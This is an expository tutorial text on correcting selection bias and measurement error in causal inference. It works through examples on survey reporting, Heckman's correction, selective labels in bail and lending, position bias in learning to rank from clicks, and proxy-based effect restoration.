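The general proof covers longer paths between Y and S. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference (Supplemental Material)* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) models these paths as chains of intermediate variables. In these models, each extra variable cuts the bias to roughly a fifth of its previous size, but never to zero. A target can therefore be unrecoverable in theory even when the bias is too small to matter.

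We can recover the rate of high earners if we know the two reporting probabilities as well as the graph, which is not enough on its own. Each high earner in the sample counts as 1/0.9 people and each of the others as 1/0.3. This gives 450/0.9 = 500 high earners and 150/0.3 = 500 others, a rate of 1/2. The method is inverse-probability weighting, with the probability of entering the sample in place of the probability of treatment.

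The estimated rate depends only on the ratio of the reporting probabilities, so an error in that ratio makes the estimate wrong. If high earners are three times as likely to report, an analyst who assumed they were twice as likely would estimate 60%, and one who assumed four times would estimate 43%. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl consider such probabilities often impossible to obtain, and give salary reporting as an example. Search engines are an exception, because their operators can measure how a result's position affects its chance of being noticed.

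### What survives selection on the outcome

Now suppose that training does have an effect, and that people again report with probability 0.9 or 0.3 depending on their earnings:

| Group | High earners | Others | Share with high earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, population | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| Untrained, population | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| Trained, sample | 270 | 60 | 82% |
| Untrained, sample | 180 | 90 | 67% |

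The difference between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 15, but the odds ratio stays the same. The odds of high earnings are the number of high earners divided by the number of others. The odds ratio is (300/200)/(200/300) = 2.25 in the population and (270/60)/(180/90) = 2.25 in the sample. Selection on Y multiplies both groups' odds by 0.9/0.3, so the factor cancels in their ratio.

Case-control studies in epidemiology rely on this property because they recruit people with a disease and people without it separately. An odds ratio differs from a ratio of probabilities, however. Here the odds ratio is 2.25, but training makes high earnings only 1.5 times as likely.

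One more number recovers the rest. As Bareinboim and Pearl (2011), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, note, knowing P(x) is enough to get from the odds ratio to the difference and ratio of probabilities. In the sample, 60% of the high earners and 40% of the others are trained, and these shares are also correct for the population because selection depends only on earnings. If p is the population's share of high earners and half of the population is trained, then

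0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.5,

so p = 0.5, and the two group rates of 60% and 40% follow. A randomised trial supplies P(x) by design. Randomisation is therefore useful here after all, but only because selection does not depend directly on treatment. In the trial of the useless drug, where it did, the odds ratio in the completed cases is 2 instead of 1.

Sometimes conditioning on another variable recovers the odds ratio. Bareinboim and Pearl discuss a study that overestimated the effect of oestrogen on endometrial cancer. Oestrogen can cause vaginal bleeding, and women who noticed bleeding were more likely to see a doctor, so the study contained too many oestrogen users. In their graph, comparing women with the same bleeding status recovers the odds ratio. This works only if the cancer has no effect on bleeding, but bleeding is a common symptom of endometrial cancer. Adding that effect to the graph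 makes bleeding a collider, and conditioning on it no longer recovers the odds ratio.

### Combining the sample with a census

If Y depends on S even given X, it may still be independent of S given X and some further variables C. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl show that the target is then

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, S = 1) P(c | x).

The first factor comes from the skewed sample, and the second from unbiased data such as a census. Suppose graduates are more likely to answer the training survey, and nothing else related to earnings affects who answers. Graduates make up 70% of the trained respondents but 40% of all trained people. If 80% of trained graduates and 50% of other trained people have high earnings, the share of trained respondents with high earnings is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%. Using the census shares, the estimate for all trained people is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%.

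The formula requires the census to record education and training for the same people, since it uses P(c | x). The causes of selection do not themselves have to be in C, as long as C and X block every path between Y and S. If the census covers the outcome instead of X, the analyst can sometimes recover P(x | y) and convert it with Bayes' rule. What has to be measured depends on the route:

| Target | Condition | Skewed sample | Unbiased data |
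|---|---|---|---|
| P(y \| x) | Y independent of S given X | X, Y | none |
| P(y \| x) | Y independent of S given X and C | X, Y, C | X and C together |
| P(y \| x) | X independent of S given Y and C | X, Y, C | Y and C together |
| P(y \| do(x)) | Z, unaffected by X, blocks the back-door paths and, with X, separates Y from S | X, Y, Z | Z |

One test on the graph shows whether a suitable C exists among the variables measured in both datasets. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl proved only that such a C is sufficient for recovery, so recovery may still be possible when the test fails.

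### Confounding and selection together

The last row of the table combines two corrections. Its formula is the back-door formula with the outcome probabilities taken from the skewed sample:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S = 1) P(z).

Unlike the formula for P(y | x), this one uses P(z), so a census that never asked about training would do.

Unbiased data on all of Z may be expensive. Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, in *Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases* (2018), give the example of a hospital that wants to know a drug's effect on recovery. Removing the confounding requires adjusting for a genetic condition, Z₁. Patients with severe headaches, Z₂, are more likely to come to the hospital and so to enter the data. Testing the general population for the genetic condition would cost too much, but data on headaches are available. In their graph, the effect is

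P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z₁, z₂, S = 1) P(z₁ | z₂, S = 1) P(z₂),

where the sum runs over z₁ and z₂.

For example, suppose that 60% of people with severe headaches have the condition, compared with 20% of everyone else. If half of the hospital's patients have severe headaches, 40% of all its patients have the condition. If only 10% of the population has severe headaches, the condition's true frequency is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%. The formula corrects the estimate from 40% to 24% without a genetic test on anyone outside the hospital.

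The general version splits the covariates into a part Z^T with unbiased measurements and a part without. It is valid if and only if three conditions hold:

- Z contains no variable on a causal path from X to Y, apart from X itself, and no descendant of such a variable.
- Z and S together block every non-causal path between X and Y.
- Z^T separates Y from S once one deletes the first arrow of each causal path from X to Y.

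Correa, Tian and Bareinboim also give an algorithm that lists every valid choice, so an analyst can look for the cheapest.

Two sets of covariates can both control for confounding even when the skewed sample reproduces the population distribution of only one of them. *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* (Bareinboim and Tian, 2015) gives a graph with two such back-door sets. The paper also shows that when the data cover every variable in the graph and there is no external data source, the effect of X on Y is recoverable if and only if neither Y nor any variable that affects Y along a path avoiding X is a cause of selection.

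### Trials and regressions

For a trial with unrepresentative participants, the 2019 paper by Correa, Tian and Bareinboim replaces the observational probabilities with experimental ones:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, S = 1) P*(z).

The asterisk marks the population in which someone wants to use the treatment. For the antidepressant trials, Z would consist of initial suicide risk and the background factors. Positivity is still required, so if the trials excluded every high-risk patient, no weighting can recover the effect on those patients.

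He, Wang and Li (2025), in *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic*, work through a case in which positivity holds. In their simulated pneumonia trial, severe cases enter with probability 0.7 and mild ones with probability 0.3, while each make up half of the population. Averaging the recovery rates for severe and mild cases with equal weight removes most of the bias:

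| | Standard drug | New drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True recovery rate | 60.0% | 81.3% | 21.3 points |
| Trial as recorded | 52.9% | 76.9% | 24.0 points |
| After correction | 61.3% | 81.6% | 20.3 points |

The remaining errors come from chance in a sample of about 2,000. In a second simulation, with a continuous outcome, the error of the corrected distribution fell by more than half as the sample grew from 100 to 4,000 participants, while the error of the uncorrected distribution did not fall. Both simulations use the correct graph, so they test the formula but not whether researchers can work out why patients entered a trial.

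With continuous variables, regressions can replace the sums. Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, take the effect of income on loan default as their example. The data only cover people who got loans, and financial literacy, which nobody measured, affects both income and default. Job type (J) blocks the back-door path through financial literacy, and variables such as spending (V) account for who gets a loan. The linear version of their method has two steps:

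1. Among people with loans, regress default on income, job type and spending. Call the coefficients on income and spending β₁ and β₃.
2. In unbiased data without default records, regress spending on income and job type. Call the coefficient on income γ₁.

The total effect of a unit of income is β₁ + β₃γ₁, where β₁ is the direct effect and β₃γ₁ is the effect through spending. In simulations, this formula recovered the true effect, while an earlier method that used repeated regressions recovered only the association E[Y | X], which was still confounded.

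Hafer and Marx simulated selection with strict cut-offs, such as admitting a case only if the sum of two variables exceeds 5. Some combinations of values therefore never appear in the selected data, and estimates for those combinations depend on the regression having the right form. They also tested the method with an unmeasured variable that affects both selection and outcome. Such a variable violates the method's central assumption, so the formula is wrong even with perfect estimates of its parts.

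### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman published a method in 1979 for exactly that situation. Economists use it for wages, for example, which are only observed for people with jobs. In its standard form,

Y = βX + u, observed only if γX + δW + v > 0.

The error terms u and v may be correlated, because an unmeasured trait such as ambition can affect both wages and employment. By the theorem on s-recoverability, the graph alone cannot then recover P(y | x). Heckman's method adds the assumptions that the equations are linear and that u and v are jointly normal. If c = γX + δW, v has variance 1, u has standard deviation σ, and ρ is the correlation between them, the average outcome among selected people is

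βX + ρσ φ(c)/Φ(c),

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The last term is the selection bias. For people with an even chance of selection, c = 0 and the ratio is about 0.8. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = $10,000, their observed wages are about $4,000 too high on average.

The first step estimates γ and δ from data on who was selected. This requires X and W for everyone, including people without jobs. The second step regresses Y on X and the estimated ratio. W should affect selection but not the outcome. Without such a variable, the ratio is close to a straight line in X over much of its range, so the regression can hardly separate the bias from the effect of X.

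Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl prefer not to assume linearity or normality because methods without those assumptions are less prone to misspecification. As a result, they get no answer in cases where Heckman's method gives one. The accuracy of Heckman's answer depends on the distribution of the errors among people whose outcomes nobody observed.

### When a past decision determines whose outcome is known

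A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if it releases the defendant. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome a model learns to predict. The problem affects testing as well as training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented how accurate and fair credit models were for all applicants.

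A rejected applicant has no loan to default on, so the target needs careful definition. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between labels that exist but are hidden and labels that exist only after acceptance. For loans and bail, the natural target is the outcome under intervention, that is, the probability of default if the bank granted the loan, or of a missed court date if the judge released the defendant.

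If past decisions depended only on recorded variables X, then Y is independent of S given X, and a model trained on accepted cases is valid for every X at which some applicants were accepted. But a judge may notice something in court that is not in the file and that also predicts the outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations, and notes that several existing methods assume there are none. Positivity, the requirement that cases at every X have some chance of acceptance, is also doubtful. Judges and doctors are themselves trying to predict the label, so some cases have almost no chance of getting one, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues.

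Without these assumptions, the data still limit the answer to a range. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them miss their court date. Had the judge released everyone, between 16 and 36 would have missed it. If the court assigns cases at random, a more lenient judge can narrow the range. If that judge releases 95 of 100 and 21 miss their date, the rate with everyone released is between 21% and 26%, apart from sampling error. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for the accuracy and fairness that algorithms can achieve, and single values when the recorded variables explain selection and positivity holds. Ranges widen as more data go missing, as Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2022) found in *Bounding Counterfactuals under Selection Bias* when they removed records from a 700-patient drug study and bounded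 the share of patients who would recover only if treated.

Random assignment also makes it possible to compare an algorithm with a judge. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a 2017 study that used a method called contraction to show that algorithms could outperform some bail judges. In the example, the algorithm would start with the lenient judge's 95 released defendants and detain the 15 it considers riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known, so if fewer than 16 missed their court date, the algorithm did better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. The 2023 paper treats the assignment of decision-makers as an instrumental variable.

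Other methods fill in the missing labels. One assumes a bad outcome whenever several experts would consistently reject a case, so any mistake the experts share enters the training data. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares five ways of handling denied bail on Pennsylvania court records, including a new way of filling in labels, and examines whether each would be legally legitimate.

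Retraining can make the problem worse, because the new model determines whose outcomes the next one learns from, much as police patrols affect which crimes are recorded. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model scores people as θx and accepts those with a score of at least zero. If θ is positive, the model accepts only people with x = 1, all of whom have the label 1. Training on those people alone pushes θ to its maximum, regardless of what labels the rejected people would have had.

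A lender that can still collect data can correct the skew more directly by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject. If the share is 5%, each applicant approved this way counts as 20 such applicants. The lender knows the selection probabilities because it chose them, but it bears the losses on the loans that fail.

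## Click data, where the selection probabilities can be measured

Search engines, online shops and video sites train their ranking models on clicks, which are cheap to collect and come directly from users. But users click most on what they see first. Because of this position bias, a model trained on raw clicks partly learns to copy the old ranking. The field that tries to correct for position bias is called unbiased learning to rank.

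Position bias is a form of selection, since users judge only the results they look at. A search engine can move results around and measure how this changes what users look at, which costs much less than approving risky loans at random. But unlike a lender, which knows whom it rejected, a search engine cannot tell from its click log which results a user examined. If a result got no click, the user may have dismissed it or never seen it.

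### Dividing clicks by examination

The standard click model assumes that users click on a result if and only if they examine it and find it relevant. Examination depends only on the result's position k, so

P(click) = p_k · r,

where p_k is the probability that a user examines position k, and r is the probability that the result is relevant to the user.

Suppose that users examine item A, in position 1, in 80% of searches and click on it in 24%. They examine item B, in position 5, in 20% of searches and click on it in 10%. A gets more than twice as many clicks, but its estimated relevance is 0.24/0.8 = 0.3 and B's is 0.10/0.2 = 0.5, so the correction ranks B above A.

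Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, turned this calculation into a training method. They score a ranking by adding up the positions of the relevant results, so a lower total is better. Since the log does not show which results are relevant, they add up the positions of the clicked results and divide each by an examination probability:

estimated loss = Σ (position in the new ranking) / p_k, summed over all clicks.

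Here k is the position in which the user saw the result. The method is inverse-probability weighting, with examination in place of treatment. A result gets a click with probability p_k · r, so dividing by p_k makes its average contribution r times its new position. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any new ranking, even one that no user has seen.

In 1,000 searches, A gets 240 clicks and B gets 100. With raw clicks, the loss is 240 × 1 + 100 × 2 = 440 when A is ranked first and B second, and 580 in the reverse order, so the model would learn to put A first. With weights, A's clicks count as 300 and B's as 500. The loss is then 1,300 with A first and 1,100 with B first, so the model would learn to put B first.

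Positivity here means that users must have some chance of examining every relevant result. As with treatments, small probabilities make estimates from small samples unstable. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, a model trained on raw clicks did better than the weighted model when there were few clicks, and capping the weights improved the weighted model. With more clicks, the weighted model approached the performance of a model trained on complete expert ratings, while the model trained on raw clicks barely improved.

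Users also click by mistake. Suppose they click on a fraction *a* of the relevant results they examine and a smaller fraction *b* of the irrelevant ones. The weighted clicks then average b + (a − b)r, which puts results in the same order as r, so the best ranking stays the same. This argument requires that *a* and *b* each stay the same across positions. If users click on poor results because they trust whatever is at the top, which researchers call trust bias, dividing by p_k does not remove the error.

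### Measuring examination with swaps

To measure the examination probabilities, the search engine swaps the results in positions 1 and k in a small random share of searches. An item is equally relevant in both positions, so its click rate in position k divided by its click rate in position 1 is p_k/p_1. In the example, users click on A in 24% of searches when it is in position 1 and would click on it in 6% if it were in position 5. The ratio is 6/24 = 1/4, which equals 0.2/0.8. These ratios are enough to find the best-scoring ranking, because multiplying every p_k by the same constant does not change which ranking scores best.

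Joachims and colleagues tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with a random one from the first 21. They then trained a corrected model on 21 days of ordinary clicks. To compare it with another ranker, they mixed the two rankers' results on one page and checked whose results got more clicks. The corrected model beat the engine's hand-tuned ranker on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. Against a model trained on raw clicks, it won on 95, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

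The examination probabilities need not be exact. In the simulations, overestimating small probabilities did little harm, but underestimating them could be damaging. If the true probability is 20% and an analyst uses 5%, each click in that position gets a weight of 20 instead of 5.

Swaps show some users a worse ranking. Intervention harvesting avoids this by searching existing logs for results that appeared in several positions, for example because the company was comparing two rankers.

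### When position and relevance cannot be separated

Many methods estimate examination and relevance together from ordinary logs, by looking for the values of both that best predict the clicks. This can fail when the old ranker always placed the same results at the top. If A was always in position 1 and B always in position 5, the log contains two click rates, 24% and 10%, and all of these explanations fit them exactly:

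| Examination of positions 1 and 5 | Relevance of A | Relevance of B | Better item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.30 | 0.50 | B |
| 80% and 33% | 0.30 | 0.30 | neither |
| 80% and 80% | 0.30 | 0.125 | A |

A third item that had appeared in both positions would help, because the ratio of its click rates in the two positions would match only one row. More searches alone would not help.

*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) generalises this into an exact condition. It uses a graph with a point for each position and a line between two points if the same item appeared in both positions. Relevance is identifiable, up to a constant factor, if and only if this graph is connected. An item seen in two positions fixes the ratio of their examination probabilities, and a connected graph fixes all the ratios. If the graph is in two pieces, doubling the relevance of every item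 in one piece and halving the examination probabilities there changes no predicted click, as long as no probability exceeds 1.

When other factors, such as the type of result, also affect examination, each combination of factors needs its own point in the graph. Chen and colleagues found 20,704 combinations of position and result type in TianGong-ST, a set of logs from the Chinese search engine Sogou, and the graph split into 2,900 separate pieces. A more detailed click model can therefore make relevance impossible to recover from the same data.

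K − 1 well-chosen swaps are enough to connect a graph in K pieces. In a simulation with two pieces, a common joint method predicted clicks almost perfectly, but its relevance estimates had a correlation of only 0.71 with the true values. Adding one swap raised the correlation to 1.00. Assuming instead that two neighbouring positions had the same examination probability, which needs no new data, raised it to 0.98.

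The same item doesn't have to appear in different positions if the model predicts relevance from features, such as how well a document's words match the query. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) proves that it is enough for similar items to appear in different positions, provided that similar items have similar relevance. The paper studies two-tower models, which are common in industry and add a position score to a relevance score, then convert the sum into a click probability. In the paper's simulations, such models recovered the position bias even when the old ranker never changed its order.

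In these simulations, a strong old ranker did no harm as long as the new model could represent users' behaviour correctly. When it could not, the old ranker made the errors worse. For example, the old ranker might use 136 features while the new model has only 100 of them. The new model then lacks some of the features that explain why results are relevant. Since those results tend to be near the top, its estimate of the effect of position includes part of their relevance. Weighting each observation by one over the probability that the old ranker would show that item in that position removed the bias the old ranker added, but not the bias due to the missing features. Weighting did nothing when the old ranker's order was fixed, because positivity then failed. Adding features reduces this kind of error, but it also makes it harder to find similar items in different positions.

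### The test on Baidu's logs

Most evidence for these corrections came from simulated clicks, generated by the same click model that the corrections assume. In 2022, the Chinese search company Baidu released logs of 1.2 billion real searches, together with expert relevance ratings for about 397,000 query-document pairs. The researchers who released the data tested four corrections, and none clearly beat training on raw clicks. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) repeated and extended those experiments because some of the settings were questionable, such as examination probabilities copied from a software library.

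They estimated the position bias from the Baidu logs themselves, with three forms of intervention harvesting and one joint method. All four found a strong bias towards the top. The researchers then trained models on 1.8 million searches, with and without corrections, and tested them on 6,985 queries with expert ratings from 0 to 4. The measure, DCG@10, adds up the ratings of the first ten results, with less weight on lower positions. These are the scores for models that used text features from a language model the researchers had trained:

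| What the model learns from | Raw clicks | Corrected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Whole lists | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Pairs of results | 8.23 | 8.22 |

The first two rows use inverse-probability weighting, and the third uses a correction designed for pairs. Learning from pairs instead of single results raised the score by about 0.7 points, while the corrections changed it by at most about 0.1 in either direction. When the researchers trained whole language models from scratch, weighting lowered the score of the model that learned from lists from 8.48 to 7.45. A random order scored 6.69. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores documents by matching words, without learning from clicks, scored 9.54. This was higher than every model trained on clicks, including those that had the BM25 score as an input.

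Yet the corrections consistently improved click prediction. For models that learned from each result separately, the average prediction error (the negative log-likelihood) fell from 0.221 to between 0.213 and 0.215. This is weak evidence that the models' relevance scores improved, because knowing a result's position also makes clicks on it easier to predict.

Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. Users and experts may disagree about what is relevant, in which case clicks and ratings measure different quantities. The live test on scientific articles used clicks to measure performance, so its success does not contradict the Baidu result. The training data also contained only results that Baidu had ranked in its top ten, so the models may have seen too few bad results to recognise them. The experts rated documents from the top thousand, many of which were probably much less relevant.

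The researchers thought a lack of identifiability was unlikely because their four estimates of position bias agreed. But all four came from the same logs, and the researchers suspected that results changed position because of context missing from the dataset, rather than at random. Estimating the bias by deliberately swapping results would have given stronger evidence.

### Corrections beyond position

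In two later comparisons, correcting for position alone did little on real clicks. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 485,342 Baidu searches and tested them with nDCG@10, a version of DCG@10 on which a perfect ranking scores 1. The model trained on raw clicks scored 0.4948, and the one trained with inverse-probability weighting scored 0.4925. BM25 scored lower, at 0.4769, but the click-trained models had a strong existing ranker's score among their inputs.

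Yu and colleagues also found a reason the click model fails. Among searches with any clicks, about two-thirds had one click, a third had two and only 1.2% had more. Users apparently stop when they have what they need, so they leave relevant results unclicked even after examining them. The researchers added a third factor to the click model, the probability that a list of results gets any clicks at all, and divided by that probability as well. This raised the score to 0.5020, a statistically significant gain of about 1.5% over raw clicks.

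Other researchers have changed different parts of the model. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lets examination differ between users. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Gong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) uses a structural causal model of clicks and adds a training penalty for any bias that leaks into the ranking model's relevance estimates. The second paper reports better rankings on standard benchmarks, especially when position bias and trust bias interact.

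*A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva, 2025) presents a correction that needs no examination probabilities. Like Heckman's correction for wages, it has two steps, but it does not require linear equations. The first step predicts each item's old position from its features, and the second uses the prediction errors, multiplied by the features, to account for the effect of position on clicks. The researchers report that it beats earlier corrections on simulated clicks and on Baidu's logs. The method requires the size of the prediction errors to vary with the features, which they confirmed in tests on three benchmarks. It also requires the features to be unrelated to any unrecorded influences that affect both ranking and clicks, which they defend by argument.

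A new ranking can also be compared with an old one without random swaps. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the randomness in users' clicks instead of randomness in the ranking. One of its two conditions, a form of positivity, is that any item users might click on under the new ranking must also have had some chance of a click under the old one.

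Ranking models can now be trained on a language model's ratings instead of clicks. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a language model rated about 2.6 million pairs of queries and documents in under eight hours. On a second set of Baidu logs, a ranking model trained on these ratings scored 0.631 on nDCG@10, against 0.606 for one trained on corrected clicks. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because it was given the same rating guidelines as the experts whose ratings were used for testing. But for the most frequent queries, the model trained on clicks scored higher, at 0.627 against 0.620. These queries tend to have many results on the right topic, and clicks also reflect a page's quality and authority, which the language model had trouble judging.

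## Measurement error and mislabelled outcomes

Clicks are an imperfect measure of relevance, and medical and social data contain many similarly imperfect measures. When a confounder is poorly measured, adjusting for it removes only part of the bias.

Suppose 10,000 patients choose whether to take a drug that can cause headaches. Patients with a certain condition, Z, are more likely to take the drug and more likely to have headaches, so Z is a confounder. The patients' files don't contain Z itself, only W, the result of a quick test that misses 10% of the people with the condition and wrongly flags 20% of those without it. W is a proxy for Z, a measured variable that stands in, with error, for an unmeasured one.

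In this invented case, the drug raises the headache rate by 20 percentage points, whether or not a patient has the condition. The raw difference between patients who took the drug and those who did not is 31.2 points. Adjusting for the test result reduces it only to 27.9, because patients with the same result can still differ in whether they have the condition.

Adjusting for a mismeasured proxy of a confounder does not always reduce bias. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) examines when it does.

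### Inverting the error

Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, describes a remedy that he calls effect restoration, and credits the main idea to the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and Timothy Lash. It requires the error probabilities P(w | z) and the assumption that W depends only on Z. In the example, the test must make mistakes equally often whether or not a patient took the drug or had a headache. Then

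P(x, y, w) = Σ_z P(w | z) P(x, y, z).

For fixed x and y, this multiplies the unknown probabilities P(x, y, z) by a matrix M whose entries are P(w | z). If M has an inverse, multiplying the observed probabilities by it recovers the unknown ones. With two-valued variables, write ε for P(W = 0 | Z = 1), the rate of missed cases, and δ for P(W = 1 | Z = 0), the rate of false alarms. The matrix equation becomes

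P(x, y, W=1) = (1 − ε) P(x, y, Z=1) + δ P(x, y, Z=0)  
P(x, y, W=0) = ε P(x, y, Z=1) + (1 − δ) P(x, y, Z=0).

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

P(x, y, Z=1) = [(1 − δ) P(x, y, W=1) − δ P(x, y, W=0)] / (1 − ε − δ)  
P(x, y, Z=0) = [(1 − ε) P(x, y, W=0) − ε P(x, y, W=1)] / (1 − ε − δ).

Of all the patients, 31% took the drug, had a headache and tested positive, and 19% took the drug, had a headache and tested negative. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the formulas give

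(0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 0.19) / 0.7 = 0.30  
(0.9 × 0.19 − 0.1 × 0.31) / 0.7 = 0.20.

So 30% of all patients took the drug, had a headache and have the condition. The same calculation works for the other groups:

| Group | Tested positive | Tested negative | Has the condition | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, headache | 3,100 | 1,900 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Drug, no headache | 1,075 | 1,675 | 750 | 2,000 |
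| No drug, headache | 255 | 495 | 150 | 600 |
| No drug, no headache | 370 | 1,130 | 100 | 1,400 |

Back-door adjustment on the last two columns gives a headache rate of 62% if everyone took the drug and 42% if nobody did. The difference of 20 points is the true effect. The calculation recovers how many people in each group have the condition, but not which ones.

If, for example, the test made more mistakes among people with headaches, the analyst would need separate error rates for them. Pearl's method allows this by using a different matrix for each combination of x and y.

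### When the error rates are wrong

Suppose an analyst believes that δ is 0.1 when it is 0.2. The first restored probability becomes (0.9 × 0.31 − 0.1 × 0.19) / 0.8 = 0.325 instead of 0.30. Making the same mistake in all four groups gives an estimated effect of 25.4 points. The correction removes less than a third of the bias that remained after adjusting for the test result, and a larger sample would not reduce the rest.

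Sometimes an analyst can tell from the data that an assumed error rate is wrong. If the analyst assumes that δ is 0.3, the formula gives −133 people with the condition among those who took no drug and had no headache. Pearl points out that such impossible probabilities mean the data contradict the assumed error rates or the graph. In every group, the share testing positive must lie between δ and 1 − ε. This share is lowest among people with no drug and no headache, at 24.7%, and highest among drug takers with headaches, at 62%. Ignoring sampling error, the data therefore rule out any δ above 24.7% and any ε above 38%, but they can't rule out the mistaken value of 0.1.

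Correcting for test errors makes the estimate less precise, even when the error rates used are correct. If a share q of some group tests positive, the estimated share with the condition is (q − δ)/(1 − ε − δ), so the correction multiplies the sampling error in q by 1/(1 − ε − δ). In the example this factor is 1.4. For a test with ε = δ = 0.4 it is 5, and offsetting it would take 25 times as many patients. When ε + δ = 1, people with and without the condition are equally likely to test positive, so the test carries no information about the condition and the formula divides by zero.

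### Where the error rates come from

The most direct way to estimate ε and δ is with a validation sample, in which researchers measure Z accurately for some of the patients. If they retest 500 patients and find that 200 have the condition, the standard errors of ε and δ are each about two percentage points. A two-point error in δ alone would move the estimated effect by two to three points, so a small validation sample can limit the precision of a much larger study.

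Researchers can also take error rates from another study. Oktay, Atrey and Jensen (2019) use models learned from a second dataset to restore a poorly measured confounder in the first. Pearl argues that P(w | z) is more likely to carry over between populations than P(z | w). In the example, 75% of the patients who test positive have the condition. If only 10% of the population had it, that figure would fall to 33%, even though the test's error rates were the same.

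When nobody knows the error rates but experts can give a plausible range, the analyst can repeat the calculation for values across that range and report the resulting range of effects.

### Two proxies instead of error rates

A second proxy can sometimes replace the validation sample. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, derived conditions under which a causal effect can be recovered by using two independent proxies to work out the error rates from the data. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, showed that the effect can be identifiable even when the error rates are not.

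Suppose the files also contain a second test for the condition, V, and nobody knows how accurate either test is. Among patients who took the drug, the records show:

| Result of second test | Had a headache | Positive on first test |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Negative | 56% | 34% |

In the whole population, 48% test positive on the first test. A mixture of 4/11 of the top row and 7/11 of the bottom row has the same rate, since 4/11 × 72.5% + 7/11 × 34% = 48%. The first test's positive rate depends only on the share of people who have the condition, so that share must be the same in the mixture as in the population. The mixture's headache rate is 4/11 × 72.5% + 7/11 × 56% = 62%, which is what the population's headache rate would be if everyone took the drug. The same steps for patients who did not take it give 42%.

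For variables with more values, the formula is

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | V, x) P(W | V, x)⁻¹ P(W),

where the first factor is a row of probabilities, one for each value of V, the second is an inverse matrix, and the third is a column of probabilities, one for each value of W.

The method relies on independence assumptions instead of known error rates. Among people who have the condition, and among those who don't, the first test's result must be unrelated to the drug and to the second test. The second test's result must be unrelated to headaches once the condition and the drug are fixed. If both tests tended to fail in dehydrated patients, the first assumption would be false. The matrix must also have an inverse. With two-valued tests, this means the two tests' results must be correlated both among patients who took the drug and among those who did not, which the analyst can check.

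### Proximal causal inference

Many confounders, such as a patient's general state of health, have no accurate test. Proximal causal inference extends the two-proxy method to them. In *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020) note that the variables researchers adjust for are often only proxies. In their method, the analyst sorts the variables into common causes of treatment and outcome, treatment-inducing proxies and outcome-inducing proxies. A treatment-inducing proxy relates to the outcome only through the confounder and the treatment. In HIV therapy, one example is an immune cell count, which doctors use to decide on treatment but which only roughly reflects the state of the immune system. An outcome-inducing proxy relates to the treatment only through the confounder, as a score on a memory test might.

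If the relationships are linear, the method takes two regressions:

1. Regress the outcome-inducing proxy on the treatment, the treatment-inducing proxy and the common causes.
2. Regress the outcome on the treatment, the common causes and the predictions from the first regression.

The coefficient on the treatment in the second regression is the causal effect, because the predictions stand in for the confounder. Using the outcome-inducing proxy itself instead would generally leave bias.

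Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues applied this to 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 had a catheter inserted into the heart within a day. An ordinary regression estimated that the procedure reduced survival over the next 30 days by an average of 1.25 days (standard error 0.28), while the proximal estimate was a reduction of 1.80 days (standard error 0.43). The researchers used four blood measurements as proxies. They had no medical reason to put any of them in one category rather than the other, so they assigned them by how strongly each predicted treatment or survival. Strength of association can't show that a proxy is valid, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about catheters.

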